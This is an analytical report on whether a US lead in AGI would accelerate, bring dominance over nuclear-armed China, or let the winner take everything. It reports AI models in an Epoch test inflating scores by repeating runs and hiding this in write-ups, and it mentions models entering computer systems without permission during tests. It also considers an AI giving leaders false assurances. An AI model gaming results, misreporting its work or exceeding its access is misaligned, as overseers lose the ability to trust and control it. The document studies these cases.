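Anthropic's own statements are close to this. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the company had already exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that another Anthropic document, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

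These figures all draw on the same company's internal data, so they do not independently confirm one another. METR analysed the data independently, which makes its estimate much more reliable than a press release. But outsiders cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Redacting it is sensible if methods leak easily, and a company with a safe lead would have less need to do so.

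The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's central calculation gives 1.9, reasonable changes in method give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. One explanation for the drop is that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals. METR offers two others, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz points out that unreleased models matter too, because anyone who looks only at public ones could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has not otherwise changed.

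AI does much worse when it has to produce the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

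OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up.

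The human method was evidently in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still fell short of the published result. So carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as finding one. However, the test covered only one method and allowed each model far fewer experiments than a real lab would run.

Other tests show the same weakness. In November, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six leading models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

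These failures are compatible with a twofold speed-up. AI can write and check code very quickly while people decide what is worth trying, so a lab can get faster and still need people to run it. But in the model above, r governs growth only once R rises with A, and R cannot do that while it depends on the judgement of a few hundred people. A single doubling of speed is therefore almost no evidence about whether r is above 1, though further rises with compute held steady would be considerable evidence.

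Larger speed-ups in AI research may come soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration from continuing over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its models could be leading its research by mid-2027. Trends of this kind have recently exceeded most forecasts, but Todd's extrapolation assumes that the models' judgement will improve as steadily as their coding has.

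Progress has sped up over the past year, which also gives some direct evidence about the lead. Epoch AI put the average lag for open models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's method, with a different index, gave three months in December. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. So in calendar time, the lead has stayed about the same. If the leading American labs are moving at twice their old speed, a three-month lead now equals six months of progress at the old speed. At 1.4 times, it equals about four. Either gap in ability is wider than a year ago, but far smaller than the 30 months of normal progress in the example.

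### Two ratings

**The premise that the United States has a lead is supported.** Testers in two governments and several private groups, with different methods and different problems, all find American models ahead. In most of their results, Chinese models lag by three to eight months, with the lower figures from public general tests and the higher ones from private or specialised tests. A Chinese model that came first on private tests soon after its release would overturn this rating.

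**The premise that the American lead would grow is unsupported.** A lead of a few months would turn into years of progress if AI took over most AI research, progress then became many times faster, and Chinese labs could neither match the speed-up soon afterwards nor obtain the methods. AI has taken over part of the research at one American company, and the work there is perhaps twice as fast as before. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the Chinese lag, measured in months, has not grown. The premise could still prove true, perhaps within a year or two. It would deserve a higher rating if METR or a similar group measured a speed-up of four times or more at an American lab while the lag on private tests stayed the same or lengthened. It would look weaker if the American labs' speed-up levelled off near two times while Chinese models stayed three or four months behind.

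## Whether a lead in AGI would give dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

Suppose the United States reaches AGI several years before China and keeps that lead. The race argument holds only if the lead then gives the United States power that China cannot resist. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, means enough power to take control of the whole world. The race argument requires only dominance over China, but China has nuclear weapons.

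A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described this capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. A country that has it can lose a war and still destroy the winner's cities. To give the United States dominance over China, AGI would therefore have to take away China's ability to retaliate, or make the United States so powerful that the threat of retaliation no longer protected China.

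### The case that it would

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrent still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the deterrent, for example if AI located every missile submarine and mobile launcher or designed a defence that stopped every missile. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later weapons research and might make its sole owner "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", although the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, had no way to strike their attacker's homeland.

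Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that any state racing for a monopoly would provoke sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres, so they do not conclude that America should try.

Jim Mitre of RAND gave the Senate a more cautious version of this argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) listed "wonder weapons" as the first problem and gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to answer with a cyberattack of its own. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Another of the five problems is a broad shift in the balance of power, where Mitre noted that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

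*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a disarming attack. The attacker would have to keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented such an attack, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, does not assume superintelligence and estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare.

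### The nuclear arithmetic

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. The table groups the figures from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* and leaves out 19 warheads for launchers not yet in service.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads | Can reach the continental United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
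| Missiles in silos | 343, many of them empty | 221 | Yes |
| Long-range mobile missiles | 132 | 188 | Yes |
| Submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | 72 | Only the north-west, from northern Chinese waters |
| Regional missiles and bombers | 320 | 120 | No |

An attack that destroyed 99% of 620 warheads would leave six. Most of China's newer long-range missiles carry warheads of about 425 kilotons, roughly 28 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An American president who ordered such an attack would have to accept the possible loss of several cities.

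Destroying every launcher is much harder than destroying nearly every launcher. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of the 132 mobile launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 27% chance of destroying them all. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.92% chance of destroying each one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one error in the tracking software could leave dozens of launchers intact and one breakthrough could expose them all.

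China is more vulnerable in peacetime than these figures suggest. It stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that it had deployed at most 34 in January 2026. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six of China's missile submarines in port. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

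Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit warheads to its missiles. They conclude that even a large nuclear power would find it "impossible" to prevent all retaliation, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Their conclusion concerns existing forces and does not forecast the effects of AI.

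If China got AGI first, it would have more warheads to destroy than the United States would if it were first. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the American stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, so destroying 99% of them would leave about 37.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers in orbit could detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Pimpale expects satellites to provide only brief sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. AI could pick faint signals out of the noise and steer the drones. But someone would still have to launch the satellites and build drones that can keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable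 radar network in 2028.

But China's submarines are not the main obstacle. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the early ones were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian submarines. The United States and its allies already try to track them. If submarines became easy to detect, the American deterrent would suffer more than China's because it relies heavily on them.

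Mobile launchers are harder to hit. In a crisis they would leave their garrisons for roads and tunnels. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away takes about ten minutes to arrive, enough time for a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour to travel 10 kilometres. The attacker would need to track every launcher almost continuously, but radar satellites cannot detect launchers in tunnels inside mountains.

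China could respond by building more tunnels and decoys, which Pimpale concedes it could do fairly quickly. Ten convincing decoys for each long-range mobile launcher would raise the number of apparent targets from 132 to 1,452. China could also keep more launchers on the move and more warheads already mounted on missiles, but this would make accidents and false alarms more dangerous.

### Missile defence

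An attacker that could intercept the last few warheads would not need a perfect first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. If six Chinese warheads survived, the United States could fire seven interceptors at each. It would then have a 98% chance of stopping all six, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. But if each warhead travelled with five indistinguishable decoys, the defence would face 36 objects and the chance would fall to about 5%.

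Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit, many times the number of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network. To show how AI might make this affordable, Pimpale imagines interceptors that cost $10 million each and missiles that cost $1 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. At $1 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $100 billion, not counting launch.

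Little evidence supports even a tenfold cut. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production and launch account for 31–51% of spending. If AI did the rest, which is research and administration, for free and production and launch costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of office work, and that parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 though its components may cost only a few thousand. That is a fair point, but a factory making 100,000 interceptors would already spread the design cost over all of them, so much of the saving would come from mass production, which China excels at.

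A missile shield also encourages rivals to find other ways of delivering a bomb. In 2021 China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world before releasing a manoeuvrable glider. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance.

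### Attacks on command systems

A cyberattack on China's nuclear command would need no new satellites or missiles, so a lead in AI might bring results sooner here than anywhere else. The attacker would have to get into systems that China keeps off the internet, stay hidden, and disable them at the right moment. Only the Central Military Commission can order a launch, so cutting its links to the missile bases could delay retaliation.

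Fearon expects China to respond by isolating its command systems more strictly and by using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Isolated systems can still be breached. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran later replaced. Disabling a command system would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the missiles before China restored contact with them.

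The attacker could not rehearse the intrusion on the real system without risking discovery. If the intrusion failed or China found it early, China might authorize local commanders to launch on their own. That would make the attack less likely to succeed and raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among the possible superweapons. An unspecified weapon isn't evidence for the premise, though nobody can rule one out, and in 1930 nobody could have described the atomic bomb's effect on strategy. Fearon remarks that if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, and racing makes little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

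Any new physical weapon needs prototypes, tests, factories and trained crews. Even if AI could design one instantly, that would not shorten the building and testing. Existing programmes are already behind schedule. According to Kristensen and Korda, America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. AI could fix some of these problems, including poor planning, but a failed flight test would still take time to investigate and repeat.

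Brilliant planning also has limits against a thinking opponent. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that enemies in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. For example, if a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence cannot deduce the choice in advance.

### Why the specialists disagree

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and since nobody can test the whole operation, even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds of success. He relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors when the enemy uses decoys and deception. The two are therefore not fully independent sources.

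The main reply, set out in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their deterrents in time, but automated weapons research could put one country years or decades ahead before the other can react. Fearon's case has a real gap here, because it assumes that China would have time to respond. If AI could compress decades of design and construction into a few months, we could learn little from his historical examples.

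But the attacker has to be faster than China at construction as well as research, and China builds quickly. It started work on its three new silo fields in 2020. The Pentagon estimates that by 2025 China had put missiles in over 100 of their 320 silos. Pimpale's two to five years would leave time for a similar buildup in response, though Pimpale thinks the attacker would keep finding countermeasures faster than China could.

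A country that hides its new forces cannot use them to intimidate anyone, so it gains nothing from them until it attacks, but revealing them warns its rival. Pimpale recognises this trade-off and thinks an open build-up could make the weaker side surrender without a war. The weaker side might instead build more weapons, sabotage the leader's data centres or strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger.

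History also suggests that nuclear superiority does not automatically make a rival obey. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. In the 1980s, by Pimpale's account, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and a secret 1983 study suggested that it might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to surrender.

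### Outgrowing China

AGI might make the United States rich enough to dominate China without a war. Situational Awareness considers economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots do physical work. The American economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If it grew 30% a year while China's grew 5%, it would be ten times the size of China's after about nine years.

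Other forecasts are much lower. A RAND simulation suggests that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. After 20 years, that would make an economy about twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a more extreme possibility, in which growth accelerates as the economy gets bigger. A country that starts ahead would then pull further ahead, and could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output. A simple model shows how far the acceleration would have to go. Suppose the leader's output is 1/s, where s is the number of years until the formula reaches infinity, and the follower takes the same path one year later, so its output is 1/(s + 1). The leader's output is then (s + 1)/s times the follower's.

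| Time left (s) | Leader's output relative to follower's | Time for leader's output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 6 months |
| 0.1 years | 11 times | 18 days |
| 0.01 years | 101 times | 2 days |

The leader reaches a 99% share only when its economy is doubling every two days, and limits on land, energy or factories would surely have slowed its growth by then. A longer head start or slower acceleration makes the result less implausible, but the leader still has to sustain extraordinary growth while the follower fails to copy it.

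The essay treats copying as the best objection to its argument. A commenter replied that people leak and steal ideas at human speed, too slowly to keep up with a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. That may be true of skills and working practices, but a stolen AI model could close much of the gap at once.

Even a much richer country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which deters the United States despite its tiny economy. He compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares most can win. Wealth would become decisive if it paid for a working missile shield, but building one would mean overcoming the obstacles to missile defence.

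### CNAS's five mechanisms

CNAS stresses that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance. The country would have to use it for particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which would not always work. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The right-hand column applies CNAS's test to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What could limit it |
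|---|---|
| Faster growth and greater productive capacity | Power plants and factories take years to build, and China can copy what works |
| Influence over the world's information | China already blocks foreign media and online services, and propaganda does not disarm missiles |
| New military capabilities | They need testing and production, and China can respond |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | The leader could be the first victim |
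| Downstream political effects | Mass unemployment or unrest could weaken the leader, and frightened neutral countries could side with its rival |

The last two could reduce the power of the country that gets AGI first. A calculation that counts only its new weapons and wealth will therefore overestimate what it gains.

### What hacking and cryptography show

The hacking and cryptography results of 2026 give some evidence of what a real lead can do. A short lead should matter most in software attacks, because they need no factories. Mythos led Chinese models in hacking for about five months. That lead helped defenders, but it did not give the United States anything close to subnuclear dominance over China.

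This is only a partial test, because Mythos was far from superintelligent and nobody has shown what would have happened if the US government had used it against China with full force.

Cryptography offers stronger support for the claim that a lead in AGI would give dominance, because a mathematical discovery can matter as soon as someone makes it. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some of the mathematics behind codes meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the main American standards, though they expected it to improve. The attack also needs a powerful quantum computer, which has yet to be built. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to other findings, so a real lead in this field can be kept secret.

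Breaking a rival's codes would let a country read its messages and perhaps forge orders. But Britain and the United States read many German and Japanese messages during the Second World War and still needed years of fighting to win. No advance in AI will break every code. If the sender and receiver share a truly random key as long as the message and use it only once, the coded text contains no information about which message they sent, so even a superintelligence could not work it out from the text, though it could still steal the key or bribe a clerk.

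### Whether the builder controls its system

All these routes assume that the country with AGI can control it. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that a state that builds a very capable AI threatens its rivals if it controls the AI, but endangers everyone, including itself, if it loses control.

The condition is demanding because a disarming attack would depend heavily on AI. The system would design the weapons, interpret the sensor data, guide thousands of drones and advise leaders that the plan will work. Leaders would have to trust that advice, because no one could check all the reasoning behind it or rehearse the attack. An overconfident AI could cause a catastrophe. One with aims of its own could give false assurances, and its owners might find out only after the missiles had been launched.

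Developers can't yet rule out such problems. CNAS (2026) warns that misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, can arise in training without enemy interference and may get worse as systems become more capable. During 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. A military that can't confine a model to a test has little reason to trust it with a nuclear first strike, though these incidents don't show that a future AGI would be uncontrollable.

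Who controls the AI also matters. American companies own the leading models, so the government would need their cooperation or the power to compel it. Fearon cites research on whether a few company heads or officials could secretly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves and use it to seize power. The United States would then have nominally won the race, but that small group would hold the power.

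### Ratings

**The premise that a lead in AGI would give decisive strategic advantage over China is unsupported.** It requires a lead of years, very large cuts in the cost of building things, a rival that fails to respond, and reliable control of the AI. Testers currently measure the American lead in months. The case against the premise is good for the next few years but weaker after that, because it rests mostly on how slowly people have built weapons in the past. The claim that AI could never overturn nuclear deterrence is also unsupported.

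**The premise that a large lead in AGI would give important advantages short of dominance is supported with caveats.** Better hacking, intelligence and drones could decide a limited conflict, such as one over territory that neither side would risk nuclear war to hold. How much they helped would depend on how quickly the armed forces adopted them.

The first rating would rise if AI-designed military hardware went from concept to mass production in months at a tenth of today's cost, if trials showed that a country could track mobile launchers continuously despite decoys and tunnels, or if a missile defence reliably stopped dozens of warheads with realistic decoys. Each would matter much less if China matched it within a year. Evidence that developers could verify a very capable model's aims would remove one obstacle. Further serious failures of control would lower the rating of the weaker premise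 as well.

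## Whether the first country to reach AGI takes everything

"Winner takes all" is the claim that the first country to build AGI will keep nearly all of its benefits. A decisive strategic advantage is power over a rival, and a country could have that power without keeping most of the benefits. For example, it might be strong enough to dominate the world but still share its new medicines. A country might also win every customer without being able to defeat anyone.

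Frelinger and Mueller describe the expectation behind an all-out race as an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". This expectation combines three claims: the gains are exclusive, they are permanent, and they go to whoever reaches AGI first. Treasury Secretary Bessent's "game over" is correct only if all three are true.

### How a winner might keep the gains

Supporters of the premise suggest that the winner could block its rivals, lock in standards and customers, or grow so fast that nobody catches up.

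A leader could block rivals by force, which nuclear deterrence makes very dangerous, or by refusing to sell them its AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview, predicts that countries with their own frontier models will keep widening their lead as economies come to depend on AI, while other countries remain customers. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a similar future in which AI needs enormous computing power and can improve itself, so middle powers never catch up. But both sources are about countries that don't build frontier models, and Segal counts China as one of two dominant AI powers, alongside the United States. Their argument is therefore much better evidence about the prospects of a country like Brazil than about China's.

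Once companies are used to one country's chips and models and have built their software around them, switching is expensive, and that country's technical standards tend to spread. This lock-in does not necessarily favour the first country to reach AGI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that American labs could lose the contest for users and standards while still making slightly better models.

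Compounding growth means that a country uses AGI to earn money, spends the money on more chips and robots, and uses those to earn more. The first country to start this cycle could be far richer by the time a second one starts. This is the most serious of the three mechanisms, because it might work without a war or foreign customers.

### What the belief does to safety

Believing that the winner takes everything changes how people race, whether or not it is true. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability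 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, which is the winner-take-all case. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

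s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The table uses two teams and µ = 0.5. In the last column, each team knows the other's skill, and the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is.

| Value of second place (1 − e) | Risk of disaster, skills unknown | Risk of disaster, skills known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 42% |

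Teams have less reason to gamble when second place is worth more. More competitors raise the risk. With five teams and unknown skills, the risk is 90% when second place is worthless and still 60% when it is worth 0.75. The last column is probably closer to the American and Chinese situation, since testers publish scores for both countries' models. In that case, a valuable second place reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it.

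The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of µ, so they are not forecasts. The model also can't show whether the winner of a real race would take everything, because the modeller chooses the value of e. But teams respond to the value they expect second place to have, so two governments that wrongly believe it is worthless will cut safety as much as if it were.

Later models have the same limitation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the premise outright by setting the second mover's market share at about zero. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues vary the winner's advantage from 0 to 1 and find that a smaller advantage makes it easier for two countries to sustain a pause.

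*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, it would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in risk if it is removed before the other factor in the model, and 65% on average across the two possible orders. But Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes the companies race at the assumed speed, so the result shows how strong the incentive to be first would have to be to explain such a race, not whether it is that strong.

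### What the AI market shows

Arbel and Tokson give examples of AI breakthroughs whose gains were not exclusive to the company that made them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release itself revealed the most useful fact, that the approach worked.

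They also acknowledge exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. A few countries have kept their lead in these for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by doing. AI also depends partly on such factories and skills, through its chips, so a country that leads in AI might keep its lead even though ideas are easy to copy.

Prices also suggest that sellers have kept little of the gain. Luong compares models using an Artificial Analysis index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both scored 47, but GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Kimi K2.5 $1.20. OpenAI's o1 cost $26.25 and scored 31. So less than a year and a half after o1 appeared, customers could buy a much better model for under a twentieth of the price. Beijing subsidises some access to Chinese models, which explains part of the price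 difference between the two countries' models but not the overall fall in prices.

Companies that never held first place have also won large numbers of users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes this as a deliberate bet on cheap, exportable models rather than the most powerful one.

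Luong thinks wide use could itself become an advantage, because users improve the models and factories generate data that competitors lack. That would be a form of lock-in, but it would benefit the most widely used models rather than the first. The lock-in may also be weak, because many of the 100,000 versions are probably experiments and a developer who can download one model can usually download another. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI, meaning that, unlike a telephone, a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it. They accept that companies might still find lasting advantages in cost, speed or reliability.

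### Whether AGI would break the pattern

This evidence comes from companies that publish their work or sell access to it. A company with AGI could keep it for internal use, and a government could order the company to do so. Rivals would then have no model to study and might not know that one existed.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives a reason to expect gains to spread anyway. AGI would supply an enormous amount of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. To make the most money, American companies would sell their AI's services abroad. For example, an AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell such advice, the factory's owners could keep most of the profit.

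Trade among other countries could also keep one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all countries had AGI and growth sped up as economies got larger, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow America. To avoid this, the leader would need more than half of world output. The essay calls that plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

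The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. It would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. Reaching AGI first would make it possible for the country to keep the gains to itself, but it would still have to choose this policy and enforce it, perhaps against the wishes of its own businesses and allies.

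### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has once before been the only country with a revolutionary technology. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019). The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from keeping control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

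One reason is that the American nuclear monopoly was much weaker in practice than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the period, puts the American arsenal at 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, not one crew hit the target. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and did not expect atomic bombing alone to defeat it.

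The monopoly probably brought America some benefits. According to the same history, it made the Soviet Union more cautious for a few years, and fear of the bomb helps explain why Stalin withdrew from Iran, dropped his demands on Turkey and Japan, and accepted defeat in Berlin when the Western airlift succeeded. The history acknowledges, however, that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders weighing a nuclear response when they planned the Berlin blockade.

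A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suspects that the United States did have a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet bomb, but chose not to. That is hard to believe of 1946, when the United States had nine warheads, but less so of 1949. Even if the commenter is right, the United States could have made its monopoly permanent only by attacking or credibly threatening a recent ally. Testing the first bomb did not by itself secure a lasting monopoly, though a country that leads in AGI might be more ruthless or have a less bloody way to stop its rival.

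The Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States and still got most of what it wanted from nuclear weapons, which was to deter an American attack. Sam Roggeveen points out in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the order mattered far more during the Second World War, when a German or Japanese bomb could have changed the outcome. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. If the same is true of AI, being first matters most to countries already at war.

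### Electricity and the countries that used it

AI has many more uses than a bomb, so electricity or the computer may be a better comparison. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they raise productivity across many industries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that no country can monopolise such a technology, and that the countries that spread it through their whole economy gain the most. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) reviews the book in which Ding makes this case.

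Ding's history contradicts the usual story that countries rise by dominating the newest industry. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands mainly because iron machinery gradually spread through its entire economy, not because of its cotton mills. America later overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing, without leading in chemicals, the glamorous industry at the time. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading faster and more widely in the United States.

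These are only three cases, and historians can explain each of them in other ways. The cases count against the idea that the inventor keeps the gains, but they don't show that leads are short. Britain was ahead for decades, and countries that industrialised late suffered badly for it. A country that adopted AGI quickly could likewise stay ahead of a slower one for a long time, whichever of them built it first.

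One objection to the comparison with electricity is that AGI might do the inventing and much of the planning itself. With electricity, people had to design better motors, rearrange factories around them and train workers, which took decades. If AGI did that kind of work, the country that had it could move on to the next technology before others had copied the last.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), tests this idea with a model of two competing economies. In the model, a lead widens because using AI improves it and better AI gets used more widely. The lead narrows because copying closes the gap in quality, and the gap in use also tends to close. In the simplest version, a lead grows by itself if the product of the two widening effects is greater than the product of the two rates at which the gaps close.

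Sytsma simulated 4,000 futures. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the economies moved back towards equality. In the rest, the lead kept growing but was small, with the leader's income on average about 30% higher after 20 years. AI sped up its own improvement in 96% of the hundredfold cases.

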